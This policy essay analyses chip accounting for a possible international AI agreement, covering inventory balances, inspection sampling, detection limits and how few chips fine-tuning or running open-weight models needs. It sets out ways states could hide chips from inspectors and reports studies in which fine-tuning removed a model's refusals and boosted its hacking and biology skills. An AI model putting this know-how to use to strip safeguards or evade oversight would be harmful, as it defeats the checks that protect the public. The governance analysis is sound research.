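# Should AI chip accounting cover misuse, or only advances at the frontier?

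## What chip accounting is and what a tolerance means

Chip accounting means checking that the AI chips a state has made or acquired match the chips it has declared, exported or destroyed. Several groups of researchers have proposed it as a basis for an international agreement on AI, much as counts of uranium and plutonium support treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. No such agreement is in force. An inventory this large is unlikely to balance exactly, so states that wanted an agreement would have to decide how large a shortfall inspectors should aim to catch. The tolerance is the number of unaccounted-for chips below which the regime does not aim to detect a shortfall or act on it.

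### AI chips and what they do

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running large AI models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It gives the price of sixteen H100s in 2025 as about $500,000.

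Developers use these chips for several jobs. Training creates a model. A program runs through enormous amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. This takes more computing than any other part of development. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, and it uses a small fraction of the computing that the original training did. Inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions from it. The same chip can do all of these jobs, so a count of chips shows how much computing a state has but not what the state uses it for. Checking how chips are used is harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

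The case for counting chips starts from the fact that data, algorithms and model weights are harder to count. These are files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, whereas a stolen chip is physically missing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make computing hardware governable: large installations are detectable, owners can exclude others from using a physical device, computing power is easy to measure, and very few firms make the chips.

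Chip accounting relies heavily on the supply chain being concentrated in a few firms. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of verification methods from the Existential Risk Observatory, reports that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An inspectorate could therefore record nearly every new chip when it is made by watching a handful of sites, although Scher and colleagues caution that China has its own emerging supply chain.

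Power use can also help locate data centres, since a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise prioritising chip tracking over searching for data centres, partly because covert sites may be hard to find and partly because advances in distributed training will let many small sites work together as one large one.

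### The accounting balance

Nuclear inspectors have a standard sum for this purpose. A glossary of the US Department of Energy gives it as the opening inventory, plus increases, minus decreases, minus the closing inventory. For chips it becomes:

unaccounted chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − destruction − declared closing stock

A hypothetical state has only H100 chips. It begins the year with 200,000, makes 30,000, imports 50,000, exports 20,000 and destroys 10,000, so it should have 250,000 left. It declares 247,000, and inspectors confirm that those are present. That leaves 3,000 chips unaccounted for, or 1.2 percent of the expected stock.

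Smugglers may have taken the missing chips, a warehouse may have scrapped a batch without filing the papers, or a customs office may have entered one shipment twice. The balance doesn't show which of these happened, but the cause can't be measurement error, because chips are countable. Measurement error is the usual explanation in nuclear accounting, where a plant that processes plutonium in bulk never measures it exactly and some discrepancy is normal. According to the Department of Energy's glossary, the discrepancy for countable items should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem that someone should investigate.

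Each term in the sum needs evidence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, listing the location, type and quantity of chips and, where available, their serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, which prevents the easiest false entry, a working chip reported as broken.

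A state might also lie about the closing stock. Suppose the invented state hid its loss by declaring all 250,000 chips present. Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for how many they must check. If M chips are absent out of N declared, and the inspectors want a probability p of hitting at least one absent chip in a round of checks, the sample is:

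n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Inspectors can detect a large loss from a declared stock by checking a small sample, but the sample they need grows steeply as the loss shrinks. If 3,000 chips are missing, checking about 190 gives a 90 percent chance of exposing the false declaration. If 25 are missing, inspectors would have to check about 23,000 for the same chance.

Neither the balance nor the sampling can detect chips that were never recorded. If the state left 3,000 chips out of its opening declaration, or smuggled them in later, the balance would still come to zero and every serial number would match. Finding such chips requires a search using satellites, electricity records, informants and intelligence services. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that reliable tracking of new chips would limit this problem to the stock that existed when the agreement began. That stock is already large,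 and researchers cannot trace all of it to its owners.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

People debating how many chips may go missing often confuse four quantities. The table applies them to the invented state and its 3,000 unaccounted chips.

| Number | What it fixes | Value in the example | Consequence for the 3,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | What the agreement forbids | More than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites | A breach, if any 17 of them are in one place |
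| Significant quantity | How large a loss would matter | 20,000 | Too few to bring about the feared outcome |
| Detection limit | The smallest hidden facility that a search would probably find | 10,000 | A search would probably miss them |
| Action trigger | The gap that starts an inquiry | 100 | An inquiry opens |

The legal limit of 16 comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues, who derive it from training time. Sixteen H100s running at realistic efficiency need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring of training would start under the draft. They need about two years to reach 10²⁴, above which training would be banned. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 relatively easy, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their limit is hundreds of times stricter than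 what a search from outside could reliably police, and they rely on domestic authorities, sales records and whistleblowers to find the smaller clusters.

The detection limit in the table is Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for an undisguised facility. They acknowledge that it rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also depends on the detection method. Inspectors with access to a declared building could notice 25 missing chips if they checked enough serial numbers, but they might overlook 3,000 chips in a warehouse they had no reason to visit.

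The other two values are invented, because nobody has settled them. An action trigger can be set far below the rest, since requesting shipping papers takes little effort. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should trigger a response to a violation.

A significant quantity is harder to define for chips than for plutonium because chips are not used up, so a small number running for a long time can equal a large number running briefly. For example, 16 H100s could do in two years about what 1,600 could do in a week, if both groups of chips worked together equally well. A figure such as 20,000 chips therefore means little without a time period and an account of what the owner could accomplish in it.

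### A goal for inspectors, and no permit for states

The term "significant quantity" comes from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects civil nuclear plants, defines it in its *Safeguards Glossary* as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The figure allows for losses in manufacture and differs from the critical mass, which is the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction.

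The significant quantity determines the inspectors' workload. The IAEA plans its inspections so that it would have a good chance of discovering if a state diverted one significant quantity between them. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that halving the plutonium value to 4 kilograms, the figure the US Department of Energy uses, would require inspections about twice as often, which is one reason the dispute over the nuclear values is political as well as technical.

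A state is still not allowed to keep 7 kilograms of plutonium in secret. Baker mentions a few reported cases, including ones in Yugoslavia and South Korea, in which tiny amounts of material left safeguarded facilities. Baker records these as diversions even though the amounts were far below what the system is designed to detect.

A tolerance for chips would work in the same way. If the agreement sets the significant quantity at 20,000 chips, it designs its inspections to detect losses of about that size and reserves heavier responses, such as a challenge inspection of a suspect site, for evidence of such losses. Much smaller discrepancies can still prompt queries about paperwork. A state that keeps 3,000 chips in an undeclared building still has almost two hundred times the legal limit, and if an employee revealed the building, the state could not use the tolerance as a defence.

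The distinction matters because negotiators can set any legal limit they like, and can lower the significant quantity if they come to fear something that needs fewer chips, but neither decision makes a hidden building easier to find. In the example, the significant quantity is twice the detection limit, so inspectors can plausibly meet their goal. If the negotiators had chosen a significant quantity of 100 chips, they would have promised more assurance than the searches could provide.

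### What exists at the end of 2026

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most explicit about accounts and registers. They say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals that combine computing thresholds with some tracking of chips: one from a group led by Al Ramiah, one from a group led by Miotti, and one from Aguirre.

American export controls are most of what exists in its place. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The width of that range suggests how far current practice is from a balanced ledger. In November 2026 the US Commerce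 Department issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in the controls (Dille, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, 2026).

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some way to verify where exported chips are. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 includes periodic on-site audits or inventories as one option (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In mid-November the bill was still being negotiated as part of the annual defence bill. Even if it passes, it will cover American exports and not any state's whole stock of chips.

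Diplomacy has gone less far. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI, but did not explain how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither step involves counting chips. Verification between the two countries remains a research subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese scholars, explores its possibilities and limits.

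### Which fear should set the number

The IAEA could derive its 8 kilograms from one feared object, a nuclear explosive, but an AI agreement has no single equivalent. Some of its supporters mainly fear frontier advancement, which means building systems more capable than any that exist or than the agreement allows. This has so far taken thousands of chips or more. Others worry at least as much about misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause serious harm, for instance in a biological or cyber attack. Someone with that aim may need only to fine-tune or run an existing model. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing computing power, accept that dangerous uses on a small scale will probably need other remedies. The size of the tolerance, and with it the cost and credibility of the whole inventory, depends on whether negotiators base it on frontier advancement or misuse.

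## Frontier advancement and fixed dangerous capabilities

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner divided the aims of AI policy into two kinds. A frontier target concerns the most capable systems of the day, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A government that wants to know how quickly companies are approaching human-level AI can concentrate on the few largest training runs. If it wants to keep terrorists from using AI to engineer smallpox, it has to worry about every system that could help them, and the number of such systems grows each year.

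Toner shares most of the fear behind proposals for strict controls. She agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she doubts that the remedy is to indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading. To explain why, she imagines a world in which technical advances kept reducing the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon. Inspectors could begin by watching large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks AI does develop this way, although nuclear technology did not.

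### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the mechanism with a small model. A developer spends a sum of money i on computing for training. The hardware of the day turns the money into a number of operations, f_h(i), and the algorithms of the day turn those operations into a level of performance p:

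p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, as engineers build chips that do more per dollar and researchers find algorithms that get more out of each operation. Each year, a developer can therefore reach a given level of performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, or get a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

The cost of training the best language model has risen as the biggest developers have raised their budgets, while the cost of matching an earlier model has fallen. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and the amount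 of computing each dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually be the first to develop a dangerous ability. Mid-sized companies can afford to reproduce it some time later, and individuals later still, by which point the largest spenders are well ahead. The researchers therefore argue that overseeing the few largest developers can address the most severe risks for a while, and that governments should use that time to prepare for the ability becoming common.

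How long that takes depends on how fast the required training computation falls, and estimates differ widely. Ho and colleagues, in a 2024 paper covering 2012 to 2023, found that the training computation needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much faster rate for 2023 to 2025. For each capability level on a composite index of benchmarks, it fits a line over time through the models that reached that level with the least training computation. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following year was around 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

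To see what the disagreement means for an inventory, suppose a dangerous capability first takes 100,000 chips to train, and later developers train for the same length of time on the same kind of chip.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.1 years |

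A satellite search could probably find as few as 10,000 chips, and the draft treaty's legal limit is 16. The table assumes that the rate stays steady over a very long fall, which no study has observed, so the last column is the less reliable one. Even at the slowest rate, negotiators who set the tolerance by this capability would have to lower that tolerance by two-thirds every year.

Someone who obtains a finished model can skip training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Running costs are falling too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from models that cost more to run. For users, too, a fixed capability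 gets cheaper while advances at the frontier often cost more.

The most direct measurement comes from Epoch AI, which in 2025 compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single top-end gaming processor, costing under $2,500, with the best models of any size. The small models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that fits on one such processor scored 53 on a composite index in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1, the leading model of December 2024, had scored 52. Epoch AI cautions that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use is probably somewhat longer. The data end in August 2025 and measure general ability, which may not track skill at making a pathogen. Still, the finding is a problem for chip accounting, which may not cover gaming processors. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer processors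 out of their analysis of verification and treat their potential for violations as an open question.

### The case for tracking every chip

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium, mainly to prevent misuse by terrorists. Its argument starts with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise. A similar group could do far more harm if an AI system guided it through designing a pathogen, finding materials and releasing it, because pathogens replicate and a small release can grow into a pandemic.

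Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect defenders to keep up with attackers. Developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a disease, and operators of power and water systems often leave software unpatched for years because they cannot switch the machinery off. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They do not expect threats to work as well on terrorists and what they call small pariah states, which are less predictable, so the remaining option is to limit what these actors can do.

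Chips are a natural place to apply the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the amount of computing that went into a model and its score on standard benchmarks, and chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that officials can locate. Under their proposal, sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Enforcement officers would visit buyers and compare what they found with the declared inventory, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that chips stayed in place, and officials would verify that old chips had been scrapped. New firmware could make a chip report its rough location or stop working without periodic authorisation. They propose measuring success by the "number of high-end AI chips with location unknown". They don't say what number would be acceptable, but their aim of tracking every chip suggests they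 would want it close to zero.

They also answer the objection that no such system would be airtight. Chip tracking is one of three layers, along with protecting model weights and putting safeguards on deployed models, and each layer is meant to stop some of what gets through the others. The United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed because neither government gained anything from letting terrorists have it, and they think rival states could agree on chip tracking for the same reason.

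This is a serious case, and it is closer to Toner's than her essay suggests. She reads the three authors as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. But they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it is valuable because it gives governments time to make society more resilient. Toner also favours delaying the spread through limited measures, such as keeping new frontier models private for months or years. The two sides disagree about how much delay chip tracking can achieve.

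On that question, Toner has the stronger argument about small groups. Performance correlates with computing, so whoever has the most chips will tend to have the best model. But someone with few chips may still have a dangerous one, because the amount of computing needed to reach any given score keeps falling. The comparison with uranium fails here because the quantity needed for a bomb has not dropped tenfold every year or two. Toner writes that export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands.

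Tracking looks more useful against a pariah state, which Hendrycks and colleagues also consider. If no one will sell or leak it a suitable model, such a state may need thousands of chips to train its own, and an inventory could plausibly reveal that many.

### The argument for a frontier-based tolerance

If Toner's distinction is sound, it supports a conclusion about how many chips an agreement can afford to lose. The argument has four premises:

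1. Misuse needs few chips.
2. Accounting cannot find so few.
3. Aiming below what inspectors can find brings cost without assurance.
4. Other controls can carry the risk of misuse.

The conclusion is that negotiators should set the tolerance by the number of chips it takes to advance the frontier, and leave misuse to other policies. This argument combines points from several authors who were mostly writing about other subjects. Toner, for example, discusses export controls and firmware but not how large a shortfall inspectors should tolerate.

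The most widely held of these claims is that misuse needs few chips. Toner asserts it with her example of eight processors, and Barnett with the small cluster that can run a frontier model. Pilz and colleagues imply it for any capability that has existed long enough. Sastry and colleagues' concession about small-scale uses also supports it.

The claim about detection comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who split verification into three tasks: monitoring the chips inside declared sites, keeping track of newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. As the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks, they expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable first, because small facilities resemble ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. They do not recommend a high tolerance. Scher and colleagues share the doubt about detection yet set their limit at 16 chips, so one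 can accept the claim without favoring a high tolerance.

Toner's uranium story supports the claim about cost without assurance, as does Barnett's view that containing a dangerous model by monitoring every small cluster able to run it may be prohibitively difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement becomes more expensive as more people become able to break the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably reply that a layer that stops one attacker in five has some value even if it assures nobody. That reply is stronger if the layer is cheap, as a licence for each sale might be, than if it involves searching warehouses for a few dozen chips.

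Those who argue that other controls can manage the risk are less confident in this claim than in their others. Toner proposes using the time before a dangerous ability spreads to prepare defences, but says that very fast progress could make this fail. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, but warn that defences may be inadequate if a model enables individuals to do enormous harm. Hendrycks and colleagues support most of the same measures but would not accept them as a replacement for chip tracking.

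The claims about chip numbers, detection and cost are reasons to think that a very low tolerance would fail, but they give no reason to think that anything else would succeed. If safeguards and defences turn out to be too weak, the inventory would be no better at finding eight chips in a basement. Nothing would then cover the risk, and the natural response would be to prevent the training of such models.

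### Cases that strain the distinction

Toner's distinction works best for a terrorist cell with a downloaded model. It fits some other cases less well, and a frontier-based tolerance would need adjusting for them.

Misuse can involve thousands of chips, as when a state runs a large cyber campaign. Pilz and colleagues point out that the amount of computing a developer controls determines how many copies of a model it can run, and a campaign might use thousands of copies to probe foreign networks for months. If the state from the earlier example devoted 5,000 of its 247,000 declared chips to such a campaign and kept them in declared buildings, the accounts would still balance.

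Scher and Thiergart describe a way to extend the accounts to cover how chips are used. An operator would add up the work it can prove its chips did and compare the total with what they could have done, to show that too little capacity was left for a forbidden training run. The method is coarse. In one of their examples, a developer declares 10²⁵ operations for a run that took 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Such a discrepancy could easily hide five thousand chips, which are about 2 percent of the state's stock.

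If the state instead put the 5,000 chips in a secret building, they would fall below the example's significant quantity of 20,000 and would probably be too few for a search to find. If it hid 30,000 chips, they would exceed the significant quantity and a search would probably find them, so inspectors would have grounds to act even though nobody was advancing the frontier. Barnett similarly argues that if models become more capable when they run for longer, and dangerous results take a lot of inference, those results may be feasible only on large clusters that the regime already monitors.

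So only some misuse needs few chips, and a tolerance chosen for the frontier will also catch large-scale misuse. Negotiators who feared state cyber campaigns could set the significant quantity somewhat lower, at the number of chips needed for the smallest campaign that worried them, provided a search could detect a quantity that small. They would have to keep revising it. If the number of chips needed fell as fast as the prices that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a campaign that takes 5,000 chips one year would take 500 to 1,000 the next. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a state's cyberweapons as a matter for deterrence.

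Post-training that produces a new frontier model is a harder case for the frontier-based view. Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after the main training run, including fine-tuning and having it practise on problems with checkable answers. If someone can advance the frontier by post-training the best existing weights, doing so may take far fewer chips than a full training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the 3,000 unaccounted chips in the earlier example could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in roughly two weeks if they worked together efficiently. Scher and colleagues estimate that the entire training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model they class as near the frontier in 2025, took the same amount of computing. That much computing could improve a stolen model considerably.

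Scher and colleagues respond by including a separate threshold for post-training in their draft. Negotiators should therefore base the tolerance on whichever route to a more capable system takes the least compute, and that route probably begins with weights someone else has trained. The security of frontier weights then affects the frontier target as well as misuse. Barnett raises the more troubling possibility that a model able to automate AI research could rapidly make algorithms more efficient through inference alone. The number of chips needed to advance the frontier could then fall towards the number needed for misuse, and a tolerance based on the frontier would be no easier to police than one based on terrorism.

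The distinction also blurs over time. A gaming processor may offer today's frontier ability in a year or two, so an agreement that caps the frontier also limits what people can later misuse. Barnett argues that intervening at the frontier is much easier than intervening later. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster, whereas the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Scher and colleagues, whose main concern is losing control of superhuman AI, also list misuse among the risks that a halt would reduce.

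However, a cap has limits as a defence against misuse. It does not affect models that already exist. Toner cites OpenAI's statement in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, so a cap would come late for that capability. Some dangerous tools may also never need much computing. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10²⁰ operations to train. Similar tools could help in designing biological weapons, and a training run of that size is a hundred times smaller than even the monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft.

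Better algorithms would also make the cap less effective over time. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ in about four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or in about 20 months if it fell 16-fold a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on computing would dramatically slow the discovery of such algorithms, and suggests combining them with other measures such as legal frameworks. Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research, and Scher and colleagues include such restrictions in their draft.

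Even so, a cap that holds for a few years makes misuse easier for safeguards and defences to handle. They would face existing models, specialised tools and slower improvement under the cap, instead of increasingly dangerous models that trail an advancing frontier by a year or two. Preventing misuse is therefore one more reason to keep the frontier-based tolerance tight enough for the cap to hold, even though the inventory will never detect the chips that a small group of attackers would use.

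## How few chips fine-tuning and small-scale misuse need

So far the claim that misuse needs few chips has rested on examples such as Toner's eight processors in a basement, but it can also be tested with arithmetic. Running or altering an existing model requires enough chip memory to hold it and enough speed to finish the job in a reasonable time. The calculations below use an illustrative open-weight model, which anyone may download. It has one trillion parameters, or individual weights, and uses 32 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes.

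### Fitting a model into memory

An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Users often store parameters at reduced precision to save space. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the illustrative model fills 500 GB:

10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB, and 500 ÷ 80 = 6.25

Holding the model therefore takes at least seven chips. That leaves only 60 GB for the text the model is working on, so a user would probably want a server with eight. At 8 bits per parameter, the model fills 1,000 GB and takes thirteen chips. The chips have to hold all the parameters, including the 97 percent not used for any one token, because the next token may need different ones.

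The illustrative model is the same size as *Kimi K2.6*, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The newer *Kimi K3* is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token, according to its model card. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model after further training, and its weights became public in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights fill 1,400 GB and require 18 chips.

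That is slightly more than the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which applies to memory (1,280 GB) as well as speed, so nobody could get round it by buying slower chips with more memory. But a user could stay under the limit by storing the parameters at slightly lower precision, or by keeping some of them in a computer's ordinary memory and accepting slower output.

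### The arithmetic of fine-tuning

A standard formula estimates the computing that fine-tuning takes:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Repurposing Language Models into Embedding Models* (2024) shows where the six comes from. For each token, every parameter involved costs two operations when the model makes its prediction, two when the error passes back through the model, and two when the program works out how to change the parameter. For 100 million tokens, which is several hundred books' worth of text, the illustrative model needs:

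6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 working at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of its rated maximum, would do this in 13 hours. Renting it for that long would cost about $110. This assumes a rate of $8 an hour, the average on-demand list price of one H100 according to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of what language models cost in security work.

| | Illustrative model | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro |
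|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| H100s to hold the weights at 4 bits | 7 | 18 |
| H100s to hold the weights at 8 bits | 13 | 35 |
| Operations to fine-tune on 100 million tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time on one H100, ignoring memory | 13 hours | 43 hours |
| Rental cost | about $110 | about $350 |

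Memory is the tighter constraint, because training a model takes more of it than running one. When fine-tuning updates every parameter, a common setup stores about 16 bytes for each one: the parameter, its latest correction, a more precise copy and two running averages. The illustrative model would then need 16,000 GB, or 200 H100s, for a job that keeps them busy for about four minutes. Lighter forms of fine-tuning leave the original parameters fixed and train a small set of added ones. They need somewhat more memory than the weights alone, and they save about a third of the operations because the original parameters don't need updating. These lighter forms fit on a server or two. Full fine-tuning of so large a model fits only if the user moves most of the data to slower memory and accepts a longer run.

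People often say that fine-tuning takes less than 1 percent of the computing used for the original training, and the worked example takes far less. The same formula applies to both stages, so the ratio of operations equals the ratio of tokens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, so the example's 100 million tokens are 1/150,000 of that amount.

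However, 1 percent is not a reliable ceiling. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) compares three families of fine-tuned models with the models they started from, and reports only that fine-tuning took less than 10 percent of the training computation in every case. For the illustrative model, 10 percent would be about 200,000 H100-hours, which would take sixteen chips 17 months and cost $1.6 million in rent. Some developers are also using more computation at this stage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's gains over K3 to "substantially larger post-training compute", without giving an amount. So although little computation is needed to teach a model a narrow skill or change its style, making it more capable in general may take much more.

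### What attackers might get for the money

The most thorough public test of malicious fine-tuning comes from OpenAI. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company trained worst-case versions of it, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. One version no longer refused harmful requests. Others were also trained on biology or hacking contests.

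Removing the refusals worked almost completely and could leave the model's general abilities intact. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so an attacker may not need any chips for this step.

Adding dangerous skills was harder. The biology version improved on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It beat OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model of the time, by one point on one of the company's biology tests and trailed it on the rest. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The hacking version had trained on 264 contest challenges, but any gain in its score on professional-level challenges was small enough to be due to chance. It could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded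 that neither version reached its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

The seven-figure budget is an assumption about the attacker, not a measured cost. At $8 per H100-hour, $1 million buys 125,000 hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for five days or 16 chips for 11 months.

The disappointing results are also specific to a model more than a year old. Wallace and colleagues trace most of the hacking failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor use of time, clumsy handling of tools and stopping too soon. Open models have improved at this kind of work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Moonshot AI reports 65.7 percent for its open model K3.1 Pro and 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The same fine-tuning, applied to a current open model, would probably produce a more dangerous hacking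 tool.

A much smaller budget produced a clear gain on an easier test. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved a hacking agent built on an open model with 32 billion parameters, using a budget of eight H100-hours, about $64 at the same price, and no outside help or stronger model. The agent's score on 36 held-out challenges rose by more than 40 percent relative to its starting score. The experiment shows how cheaply someone can improve an agent, but because the challenges came from a contest for high-school students, it provides little evidence about attacks on well-defended systems.

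### Buying ability with inference

All this concerns changing a model. A user can also get more out of an unchanged one by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could upset much of the policy built around training. Studies he cites suggest that a tenfold increase in inference on a task often helps as much as a three- to tenfold increase in the original training. He turns this into a rule of thumb, in which each "order" is a factor of ten:

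effective orders = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would gain the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude in training compute. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations.

This has two opposite effects for a chip inventory. If dangerous ability depends on heavy inference, holding the weights is no longer enough, because a thief or a downloader still needs a lot of computing power for each use. Ord concludes that open-weight models would then pose less danger of spreading such abilities, and that stolen weights would be less valuable. But someone with few chips and one important problem can wait. Suppose the illustrative model normally spends a minute on a problem, using a whole eight-chip server. A thousand times as much computing would take that server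 17 hours, and 10,000 times as much would take a week. Solving 1,000 such problems within that week would take 8,000 chips.

Ord acknowledges that the rule of thumb has limits. Many techniques reach a point where more inference adds nothing, although developers have been raising that point quickly. OpenAI, for example, demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps most where a solution is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. It is therefore more useful for finding software flaws than for designing a pathogen, which takes a laboratory experiment to check.

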